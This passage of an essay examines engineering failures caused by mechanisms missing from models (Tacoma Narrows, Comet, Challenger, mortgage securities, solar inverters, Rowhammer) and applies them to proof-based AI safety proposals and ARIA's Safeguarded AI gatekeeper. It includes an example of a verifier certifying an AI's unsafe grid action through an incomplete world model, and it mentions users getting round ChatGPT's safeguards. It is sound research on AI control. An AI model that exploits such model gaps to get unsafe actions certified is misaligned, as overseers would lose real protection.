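A more modest extension would model the bit flips but not the physics that causes them. Berger and Naseredini have written a definition of program behaviour, checked by a proof assistant, in which repeated access to one memory row can flip bits in others. They say in their draft that no widely established formal framework for this existed before. With such a definition, a theorem might read "if no row is activated more than N times between refreshes, the kernel meets its specification". The proof would be much longer, because it would have to keep a count for every row and treat even a read as changing the state. Users would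 still have to trust that N was right for their memory chips.

seL4's history shows what extensions of this kind can achieve. The 2009 proof took the compiler on trust, and later work on machine code removed that assumption for some processors. The developers are now trying to prove that programs cannot leak secrets through timing. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, says these efforts rely entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Each extension has moved the boundary of trust to a lower level, where the assumptions are narrower and easier to test. How far down proofs about the physical world can go is a wider dispute, but for memory chips the contract already has an obvious form. The chipmaker would guarantee a number N, the hardware would enforce it, and the proof would begin there. Cojocar and Leong expect new variants of Rowhammer to appear,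 so the guarantee would need fresh tests for each new generation of chips.

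## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For each case, the table gives the model people relied on, the evidence for it, and the cause of failure the model left out.

| Case | Model | Evidence for it | Omitted mechanism | Who knew of it | What made it matter | Warnings | Test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Deflection theory | Static model tests, standing bridges | Air forces on a moving deck | Nineteenth-century bridge engineers | Narrower, lighter decks | Similar bridges moved in wind from 1938 | Deck model free to twist in a wind tunnel |
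| Electra, 1959–60 | Flutter clearance at full mount stiffness | Flight tests at rising speeds | Propeller whirl on a weakened mount | Taylor and Browne, 1938 | Damage in service | The first crash | Wind-tunnel model with softened mounts |
| Comet, 1954 | Average stress and static strength | 18,000 pressure cycles on a test section | Fatigue at local stress peaks | Engineers who tested wings | Higher cabin pressure | The loss near Elba | Pressure cycles on a whole cabin with no earlier overload |
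| Challenger, 1986 | Limit on O-ring erosion | Laboratory tests, earlier flights | Slow sealing of cold rubber | Thiokol's engineers | A launch far colder than any before | Soot after the 53 °F launch | Cold ring, rising pressure and opening gap together |
| Mortgage securities, 2007–08 | Copula and default models | Defaults while house prices rose | National price fall, looser lending | Fitch, for falling prices | Lenders sold most of their loans, then prices fell | High defaults on 2004 loans | A run with prices falling everywhere |
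| Texas solar plants, 2021 | Plant models in grid simulations | Reviews of owners' data | Shutdown rules in inverter software | Inverter makers | Growth of solar power | Similar losses in California since 2016 | Voltage spikes and phase jumps applied to a real inverter |
| Verified software on DRAM, from 2010 | Memory that changes only when written | Machine-checked proof, ordinary memory tests | Bit flips caused by use of nearby rows | Chipmakers | Smaller memory cells | Intel patents by 2012 | Repeated activation of one row |

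In every row, somebody already knew something about the mechanism, and engineers of the time could have run the test in the last column. But the column lists so few tests only because investigators have since identified the relevant ones. Moisseiff would have had to choose the twisting deck model from many possible tests, most of which would have revealed no problem.

### How the mechanisms came to be left out

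Engineers in Lockheed's industry knew about propeller whirl but judged it negligible, which was correct for piston-engined aircraft. De Havilland's engineers knew about metal fatigue but thought a cabin would be safe from it. Mortgage modellers knew that house prices had fallen in single regions but gave little weight to the possibility of a national fall. In all three cases, people based their judgement on experience with earlier designs or calmer markets and did not revisit it in time.

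At Tacoma, the knowledge existed outside the model. Holloway cites Farquharson's 1949 list of ten suspension bridges that wind destroyed between 1818 and 1889, nine of them before 1865. John Roebling studied such failures before designing his own bridges, according to NASA (2013). The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that Roebling added diagonal stay cables to check any motion that wind might start, and that twentieth-century designers left them out as redundant. Bridges with stays had been steady for so long that the reason for the stays was no longer obvious. Inverter makers and chipmakers also knew things that the modellers did not, but they were working at the same time, so a grid operator could have asked the manufacturer. Moisseiff, by contrast, would have had to read old accident reports.

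A test of the Comet did not reveal how the aircraft would fail because an earlier overload had protected the metal at the window corners. Thiokol's cold ground firings probably had a similar flaw, since technicians had reworked the putty beforehand.

In the mortgage market, use of the models helped cause their failure, because it led lenders to stop collecting private information about borrowers. Data from before that change could not have shown its effects.

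Some cases fit these groups badly. The Comet and the mortgage models each belong in two of them. The Electra's equations included the stiffness of the engine mounts, but the clearance left out damage that could reduce it. Nobody has reported a failure of seL4 through Rowhammer, and its developers had listed working hardware among their assumptions. The Iberian blackout is not in the table because investigators traced it mainly to known weaknesses in rules and practice.

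Challenger fits the pattern least well, because Thiokol's engineers had measured how slowly the O-ring rubber recovered its shape and argued against the launch. The gap in the erosion model arguably did less harm than the managers' response to the warning. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that some form of human error was the dominant cause. That could include omitting a mechanism, since people decide what goes into a model, but a complete model would not have prevented every accident.

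### Bridges that outgrew their design rules

In 1977 Paul Sibly and his supervisor Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that several well-established types of bridge had each suffered a dramatic collapse.

| Year | Bridge | Type | What became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with iron ties | Sideways buckling and twisting of the girders |
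| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of parts in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, USA | Suspension | Wind on a moving deck |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with welding stresses and slight imperfections |

Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had provided all the strength that accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced a new type of behaviour. In early bridges of each type, some factor had only a secondary effect on strength or stability, but it became the main factor as the designs grew.

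This can happen without any visible sign, as with the steel rods. A designer who made each ideal rod a little longer than the last would measure the same strength every time until the length passed 444 mm. Such success can also persuade regulators. According to one historian in American Scientist, the inspector of the Dee bridge disliked its design but approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

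Growth in size doesn't explain every bridge failure in the table. A commentator quoted in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* complained that the Quebec Bridge's engineers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous steel pillars without experiments to confirm them. Yet the bridge's 1,800-foot main span was less than 100 feet longer than the Forth Bridge's. The Tay Bridge's spans were no longer than those engineers had already built. Its designer allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, which is a serious underestimate rather than a new type of behaviour.

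### The thirty-year pattern

The collapses came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, so that the limits of a design method are forgotten. According to Brady, they offered the timing as a point for discussion, not as a serious observation, but Petroski used the interval to forecast the next failure.

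Four gaps are a very small sample. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other three fell at random between them, all four gaps would lie between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. But 143 accidents can be combined into about 460 million sets of five, and if the accidents were scattered at random over the period, more than 100,000 of those sets would be about as regular. Sibly and Walker chose their bridges by how they failed and not by date, so they were not free to pick any set. Still, the doubtful place of the Tay shows how much judgement went into the choice.

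A forecast is a fairer test, because nobody can fit it to the outcome. *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, reported Petroski's forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from towers by straight cables, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. None did, and in 2004 he proposed that two footbridges counted instead. These were the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, both of which swayed sideways and closed within days of opening, in 1999 and 2000 respectively. Both were still standing, but he argued in a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, that a sudden closure could be interpreted as a major failure.

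After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* quoted Petroski as saying that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized gusset plates, the steel plates that join the beams. Engineers Ireland gives the same cause, a design error that did not bring the bridge down for four decades, until it carried too much load. Excluding the collapse was consistent with Sibly and Walker's criterion. But a window of seven years either side of 2000 covers about half of a thirty-year cycle, and by then the type of bridge in the forecast and the definition of failure had both changed. In Hayward and Brady's *Comment and Reply* (2013), Alan Hayward questioned whether the cycle was valid. Petroski expected the next test around 2030, with cable-stayed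 bridges still the most likely to fail.

The footbridges support the finding that a secondary factor can become critical, though there is little evidence for the proposed timing of failures. Designers had assumed that walkers load a bridge only downwards. Walkers also push slightly sideways, at half the frequency of their footfalls, but this had never mattered on stiffer bridges. Once the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance and pushed it further. The Solferino bridge had passed a test in which 150 people danced to a beat chosen to expose such problems.

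### Whether wider parameter ranges would have helped

Running the model over a wider range of inputs could not have helped at Tacoma, on the Texas grid or with verified software. In the deflection theory, wind does not amplify twisting at any stiffness. A plant model without a trip rule has no trip threshold to vary, and seL4's model of memory has no parameters to adjust.

Even a generous allowance for natural variation would not have prevented the Comet accidents. If de Havilland had divided its 18,000 test cycles by nine, the factor Percy Walker gave for this variation, it would have cleared the cabin for 2,000 flights, but the two aircraft broke up after about 1,290 and 900. At Thiokol, allowing for the scatter in the erosion data would have given a reason to stop flying, but that reason would have applied to warm days as much as cold ones.

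Wider input ranges would have covered the Electra and much of the mortgage losses, because both models predict trouble once the mounts are soft enough or defaults are common enough. But these values did not appear in the ordinary records, so an analyst would have needed a reason to try them, such as a cracked mount or house prices falling everywhere, and would therefore already have thought of the missing cause.

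In a book on failed bridges, reviewed by Happy Pontist (2010), the German engineer Joachim Scheer found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". He blamed, among other things, possibilities that nobody had considered.

### Whether a flexible model would have done better

A flexible model, such as a neural network, has many adjustable parameters and learns the relation between inputs and outcomes from data. It can capture an effect that no engineer specified, provided the data reflect that effect.

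Suppose an engineer breaks ten rods with lengths spread evenly from 20 to 200 mm, and the results scatter by 3 per cent around 78.5 kN. A straight line fitted to load against length typically predicts about 78 kN for a 2 m rod, with a 95 per cent interval of about 57 kN either way. The true strength is 3.9 kN, which is outside that interval. A quadratic curve, with one more parameter, gives an interval of more than 2,000 kN either way, which contains the true strength only because it is so wide. Such a wide interval is useful if the engineer takes it as a reason to test a long rod. A method that predicts from the most similar past cases would give 78 kN, with no sign that the prediction could be badly wrong.

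A model fitted to data would have done better than the erosion model at Challenger. The logistic curve of Dalal and co-authors contains no physics, but it uses temperature, which the erosion model ignored, and the flight record included four cold launches with damage. The same might be true of the solar plants, where recordings of real faults showed plants switching off but the models their owners submitted did not. However, recordings from one plant are little guide to another with different software, and they go out of date when an owner changes a setting.

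The other cases offered less to learn from. De Havilland had one specimen, and its corners were misleadingly strong. A model fitted to ordinary memory tests would predict that memory never changes by itself. Refitting the loan-default model every year helped, but more than half of its error on 2006 loans remained. Once banks had made the copula flexible enough to match market prices exactly, it gave no warning.

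The static tests for Tacoma contained no evidence of flutter, but a model that calculated how far a new design lay from its data would have given a warning. Condron made this comparison by hand. The six other bridges on his list had spans between 20 and 47 times their width, compared with 72 times for Tacoma.

Given the same evidence, a flexible model outperforms a mechanistic one mainly when the missing cause has already affected the recorded data. Once somebody identifies the cause, the mechanistic model has the advantage. For example, Euler's formula gives the strength of the 2 m rod from the stiffness of steel and the rod's dimensions, without any tests on long rods.

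### The simple models that work

All these cases are failures, because bridges that stand don't prompt inquiries. Utne Reader's *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough* argues that one major bridge failure every thirty years is no indictment of engineers, and the wider record supports this. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (Proske, 2019) combined published studies and found that bridges collapse less often than they used to. Most collapses have familiar causes, and rivers are among the most common. A single flood in Germany in July 2021 brought down at least 62 bridges, ten times as many as the thirty-year pattern contains.

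Aviation has better statistics. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated a passenger's risk of death per boarding of a scheduled flight at one in 350,000 for 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million for 2018–2022, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents to large jets since 1959, 31 of them in the last ten years. Among early jets that airlines have since retired, including the Comet, 5.65 aircraft per million departures were destroyed or damaged beyond repair in accidents. The rate for the Boeing 737-600 to -900 is 0.16.

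Better structural models explain only part of this improvement. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) credits training, regulation, safety culture and new cockpit technology. It reports that crashes of intact aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent between the second and third generations of jets, after navigation displays and terrain warnings arrived. Still, there were only 31 fatal accidents from all causes in ten years, so hidden structural mechanisms can't have caused many. The most recent counts are slightly too low, because Boeing and Airbus both omit the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, until investigators classify its cause. This omission matters here because unexplained accidents are the most likely to involve something that no model contains.

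The objection is therefore right about frequency. Cases chosen because they failed cannot show how often a tested model with few parameters fails, and in mature engineering such models rarely do. But that record comes mostly from models used inside the range where they have been tested, as with the short rods. If a thousand similar bridges have stood for their whole design life, a standard calculation puts the risk for the next one below about 0.3 per cent, provided it resembles them. For a bridge of a new shape, the thousand successes may be very weak evidence that it is safe.

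Today's models also contain corrections made after earlier accidents. Designers now test bridge decks in wind tunnels, repeatedly pressurize whole aircraft cabins, and assume in their calculations that part of an engine's support has broken. Aviation's low accident rate is evidence for simple models that engineers have corrected after failures, in an industry that investigates its crashes and makes tens of millions of flights a year. Mortgage modellers had no comparable series of national housing slumps to learn from.

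### Holloway's lessons for software

Holloway, a NASA researcher, drew five lessons from Tacoma and Challenger and applied them to software. Two of them are that it is unwise to rely heavily on theory without data that confirm it, or on data without a theory that explains them. The deflection theory is an example of the first mistake. As an example of the second, Holloway cites the booster joints, which NASA and Thiokol accepted after various tests and seven ground firings although nobody understood well why the joints opened under pressure. For software, this means trusting neither tests nor proofs alone, and in particular testing whether a proof's assumptions hold. Rowhammer supports this advice, since researchers demonstrated it by testing chips, and checking the seL4 proof would not have revealed it.

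Holloway's judgement of the launch decision is less convincing. He thought the decision was "not unreasonable" if both sides had an equal burden of proof, because the worst O-ring damage had come at the lowest temperature and the next worst at one of the highest. Like the managers' comparison, his leaves out the flights with no damage.

Holloway also advises against going far beyond existing experience and recommends small steps. Widening the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to 52 feet, as Condron suggested, would have been such a step. But the Quebec Bridge was only a little longer than the Forth Bridge, and small steps give no protection against a threshold that nobody knows about. The problem is worse in software, where one line of code can make an inverter ride through a phase shift of nine degrees and shut down at ten. Holloway mentions at the outset that software behaves discontinuously, but he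 does not discuss what this means for his advice. Tests of a bridge design at two nearby sizes give some evidence about the sizes in between, but two passed tests of a program may give none about an input between them.

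## What a safety proof about an AI's actions means when the model is incomplete

A proof about a program can cover every input, including those that no test has tried. Some AI researchers therefore want advanced AI systems to act only when a proof shows that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

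### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The verifier can treat the AI as a black box. The AI may even write the proof itself, because a proof is hard to find but can be checked with only a few hundred lines of code.

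Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A model that omits a relevant mechanism fails this condition, but the verifier cannot detect the omission because it works only with the model. Safety therefore depends heavily on how people build the model, and the paper ranks the options by how much safety each would give. The last column of the table is not from the paper and applies the lessons of the engineering failures.

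| Level | World model | How a mechanism could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | The data never showed it |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The data never showed it |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, checked against known science | No likely model contains it |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The experts overlook it |
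| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | It depends on facts that the laws leave open |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | It cannot, but few useful specifications qualify |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system can do, as each description in the seL4 proof allows everything the one below it does. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach Level 4 or 5. That is generous, because engineers wrote the deflection theory and the Texas plant models by hand, and nobody had proved that either allowed everything a real bridge or solar plant could do. Those models would have qualified for Level 3 at most.

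### One action through the check

Suppose an AI manages a power grid's reserve, the spare capacity that makes up for any plant that suddenly stops. To save money, the AI proposes cutting the reserve from 2,300 MW to 1,500 MW for the next hour. The figures are invented, but the mechanism missing from the model is the one from Odessa.

The world model contains a list of possible faults and, for each fault f, the output that the grid would lose, L_M(f). The worst entry is the failure of the largest power station, at 1,400 MW. A short circuit at a gas plant costs 600 MW. The model has solar plants running through every fault. The safety specification requires the reserve R to cover the loss from any fault on the list, so the verifier has to show that

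L_M(f) ≤ R for every fault f.

Since 1,400 is less than 1,500, it approves the proposal and issues a certificate that anyone can recheck.

If the inverters have a shutdown rule that the model lacks, the short circuit takes 600 MW offline at the gas plant and another 1,100 MW of solar power. The grid loses 1,700 MW, 200 MW more than the reserve, and the operator has to cut off customers.

The inequality that the verifier proved is still true, because it concerns the losses in the model. The claim that mattered to customers was L(f) ≤ R, where L(f) is the real loss, and that is false. To get from the proved inequality to the claim about the grid, someone also has to establish that

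L(f) ≤ L_M(f) for every fault f.

The verifier cannot prove that the model is complete, because that is a claim about inverters, gas plants and cables. Rechecking the certificate would not reveal an omission from the model, because every step in the certificate is correct.

An inaccurate model can still meet the missing condition. If it overstates every loss, the proof's conclusion will still be true, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask modellers to err on the cautious side where they can. Modellers can do this much more easily for quantities already in the model than for a cause nobody has thought of. An engineer might cautiously raise the 600 MW to 700 MW and still be 1,000 MW short.

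### A small chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for a model that might be wrong. Suppose an AI meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most e at each step. Then the AI meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − e)^n

because the model has to be right n times in a row. The table works this out for several values.

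| Chance of error per step (e) | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that sets the reserve every hour takes about 14 months to complete 10,000 steps, while one that adjusts a machine every second takes less than three hours. The probability is a minimum because many model errors do no harm. For example, a grid that loses 50 MW more than predicted would usually still have enough reserve.

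When e is 0.0001, the proof supports a 37 per cent guarantee over 10,000 steps, and when e is 0.000001 it supports a 99 per cent guarantee. The proof is the same in both cases, so the strength of the guarantee depends on e, which comes from outside the proof.

### Where the error rate comes from

The paper asks for "reason to believe" that e is small. The plainest reason is a record of trials in which the model was never wrong. If the chance of an error is e per trial, the chance of N trials without one is (1 − e)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest e that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level:

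e ≈ 3/N

To show that e, the chance per step that something unexpected happens, is below 0.000001, an engineer needs three million trials without a surprise. At one trial an hour, that takes about 340 years. A clean record as long as the planned operation proves little. After 10,000 clean steps, e could still be 0.0003, so the guaranteed chance of completing the next 10,000 steps without a surprise is only 5 per cent. A statistician who started with no opinion about e would put that chance at about 50 per cent.

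Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a failure. One can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is 63 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence the limit is three per million miles. They add that this holds only if driving conditions stay the same, and that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

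The space shuttle's record shows how weak such evidence can be. None of the 138 field joints that inspectors examined had burned through, so the rule limits the chance of a burn-through to about 2 per cent per joint, or about 12 per cent per flight, since each flight had six joints. These limits apply only to joints like those already flown, at temperatures down to 53 °F, and the joint that failed was at 28 °F.

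The number of independent trials, N, is also easy to miscount. De Havilland put one cabin section through about 18,000 pressure cycles, but that section had an unusual history, so as evidence about other cabins the test was closer to one trial than to 18,000.

An omitted mechanism makes the error rate harder to estimate because it tends to produce errors in clusters. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong at every step on one day in a thousand, when the weather is unusual, and right on all other days. An AI takes 100 steps a day, so the average chance of error, e, is 0.001 per step. Engineers who test the model for 300 days have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no unusual day. If they see none, they have 30,000 steps without an error, and counting each step as a separate test, they would conclude that e is below 0.0001, a tenth of its true value. Counting days instead supports only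 the conclusion that fewer than one day in a hundred is bad.

If e is the true average error rate, clustered errors make an error-free run more likely than (1 − e)^n, because they spoil fewer separate periods. But clustering makes the estimate of e less reliable and undermines any plan that relies on errors occurring one at a time. If two backup components fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 trials, both fail together at most once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of reasoning as an example of how to get strong guarantees from modest components. But the two seals in each joint on Challenger were not independent, because the cold slowed them both. The mortgage models likewise underestimated how often loans in a pool would default together.

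### Sets and mixtures of models

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check an action against many world models, so they do not rely on a single model being right.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single one out. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds under every distribution in the set. The paper proposes something similar for people, in which the world model lists a range of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them.

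A Bayesian mixture gives each theory a weight, raises the weight of theories that predict the data well, and averages their predictions. Bengio, who calls his version of this approach Scientist AI, wants to train neural networks to sample theories in proportion to these weights. The main attraction is that such an AI could keep considering several explanations rather than settle confidently on one.

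Suppose an AI proposes to put 40 kN on the 2 m steel rod, which buckles at 3.9 kN. A mixture of two theories starts with a weight of 99 per cent on the theory that rods fail only by yielding, and 1 per cent on the theory that they fail by yielding or buckling, whichever comes first. Tests on short rods never change these weights, because both theories predict the same results for them. The mixture therefore gives the 2 m rod a 1 per cent chance of failing. A verifier that tolerates a 5 per cent risk approves the load, and one that tolerates 0.1 per cent refuses it. A verifier that uses a credal set containing both theories refuses the load at either tolerance, because the rod is certain to fail under one of them.

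If neither theory includes buckling, both methods approve the load. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's old weight by a factor, so a theory with zero weight keeps it regardless of the data. Bengio's approach improves with more computing, which brings the network's samples closer to the correct weights, but those weights are correct only for the theories the system can express and the data it has. With data from short rods alone, even perfect weights would leave the buckling theory's weight at 1 per cent.

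A set of models can also protect against a mechanism that none of them includes, provided that the set is loose enough to allow the mechanism's effects. This helps because it is often easier to limit the size of an effect than to list its causes. The grid model could allow any solar plant within 200 miles of a fault to disconnect, without giving a reason. The verifier would then reject a cut to the reserve, even though nobody had heard of the 10-degree rule. The mortgage modellers could likewise have allowed house prices to fall by 20 per cent everywhere at once, without working out what might cause it.

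Deciding how large a loss of solar output to allow for is hard. A limit set at the 1,112 MW lost in 2021 would have been too low a year later, when the second disturbance cut solar output by about 1,700 MW. Assuming that all the solar power on the grid in 2021 could disconnect at once would require a reserve of about 4,400 MW, roughly three times what the AI proposed. Most proposals would fail such a check, and operators would be under pressure to lower the limit. Similarly, a bank that assumed house prices might fall everywhere could hardly have issued so many AAA notes.

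Widening the set of models a proof covers also helps only if the set includes the physics that matters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge would still have passed a check against every steady wind load up to 120 mph, because that check leaves out the interaction between the wind and the deck's own motion, which destroyed the bridge.

### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

Some advocates have claimed more than Dalrymple and colleagues do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. In a talk that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant proof that the laws of physics would make harm impossible, not proof in the sense of persuading a judge.

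Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024) invited questions about safety proofs. Jobst Heitzig replied that one can only prove things about a formal model, not the real world. Since all models are partly wrong, he found it unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees. He also suggested judging actions by their worst case where probabilities are doubtful, the approach used with credal sets.

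The record of seL4 partly answers this question. Its developers have reported defects only in the unverified parts. The proof did not cover Rowhammer, but it removed the kinds of error it did cover, which are common and which attackers exploit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, made a sharper version of the objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, though he supports formal verification as one method among several.

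Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing alone, since a test result also holds only for conditions like those of the test.

The cases give it limited support, though. An explicit assumption helps if it is specific. A grid operator could have sent the manufacturer the sentence "The inverter shuts down only under these conditions", whereas seL4's assumption of working hardware was too general to point to Rowhammer. Hatfield-Dodds's question or a specific list of assumptions would have helped if the modellers had taken it to the outsiders who knew the mechanism.

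Some critics say that physics and biology lack complete rules from which to prove anything. Omohundro replies that the known laws of particle physics and gravity already cover everything in ordinary human experience, away from black holes and very high energies. Engineering models, he says, are built in layers on top of these laws, each justified by the one below.

He is right that none of the failures involved unknown fundamental physics. The air over the Tacoma deck and the charge in a memory cell obeyed known laws. But that also weakens his reply, because knowing the laws did not prevent the failures. Engineers left out an effect when they simplified a lower layer into a higher one. Ruling that out would require proving that each layer allows everything the layer below it can do. This is Level 4, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the computation would be immense.

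Some of the mechanisms were human decisions rather than physical laws. A programmer chose the 10-degree threshold, and lenders stopped checking borrowers' jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly accept that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that the laws do not supply.

Omohundro also points out that a proof does not need to simulate everything. For a weight on a spring, the energy

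E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, where m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness and x the distance from rest. It follows that x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. No simulation could establish this for all time. A similar argument works for a twisting bridge deck in still air, with the angle of twist in place of x. But in a wind that feeds the motion, E grows. On the illustrative figures for Tacoma, the twist doubles every 55 seconds, so the deck would break a limit that the proof gave for all time in about a minute. Bounding is a powerful method, but a bound is no more complete than the equations behind it.

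Bounds can also be too loose to use. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. He expects AI theorem provers to find tighter bounds, and they may well do so, but a modeller would still need another way to decide which forces to include.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small neural network is far too large for current tools to verify. This objection is weaker against the 2024 proposal than against others, because the proof there can be limited to the proposed action. Omohundro would require an AI to supply a program or plan with a proof of its safety. If the AI doesn't supply that proof, he writes, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

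Such a rule would have changed the argument on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the motor would not work. It might not have changed the outcome, because the erosion model put the worst damage slightly below what a ring could survive. Engineers could have used that model to give a valid proof that the rings would hold. The rule is useful only if the model behind the proof includes the time a cold ring takes to seal.

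Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. However, an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to account for all of them. For example, researchers flipped bits in memory chips long before anyone had a simulation that matched the measurements.

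The dispute is most heated over machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues list two goals. The first is a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving this is close to proving an ordinary software property and needs no model of the human body. The second is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strong against this second goal.

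The narrow goal is achievable because its specification lists particular dangerous sequences of actions instead of defining harm, so a dangerous sequence that is not on the list would pass. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as harm is bound to be incomplete. The Comet had a simpler version of this problem, since its cabin met the strength rule in force but the rule did not mention fatigue.

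Dalrymple and colleagues argue that theory makes engineering safer. They cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper understanding later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent a decade. The improvement is real, but it did not come from better theory alone. The theory behind the Tacoma deck was more refined than earlier theories, but engineers added the terms it lacked only after the collapse.

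### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed this approach since mid-2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA says the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to provide the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

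In 2025 nine teams began work on test applications. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two. One team is developing AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators have not used such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees. The team is writing the safety specifications and a set of test problems. The other team is verifying AI that runs business processes. A third team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

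The programme has since cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and moved the money to the mathematical toolkit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions.

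Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme ends in 2027, and grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials are still listed as later uses. As proofs grow, Ammann argues, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those most carefully. Hatfield-Dodds has a similar view of where the difficulty lies. For climate, epidemic and economic models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check consistency rather than correctness.

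ARIA also funds work on the theory of uncertainty. It lists 22 funded theory teams, whose combined expertise includes imprecise probability, the mathematics behind credal sets.

On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Applicants must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they consider, and a separate team will try to break each system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call.

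Software is a sensible place to start, because a world model of software is easier to get right than one of a power grid or a human body, and results will come sooner. But success there would be weak evidence that proofs about physical systems will hold. Attacks on each system will test the assumptions better than the proofs do, provided that attackers may target the hardware as well as the code. Ammann's later goals include verifying code against models of the microelectronics it runs on, which is where Rowhammer would belong.

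## Why optimisation steers towards a model's errors

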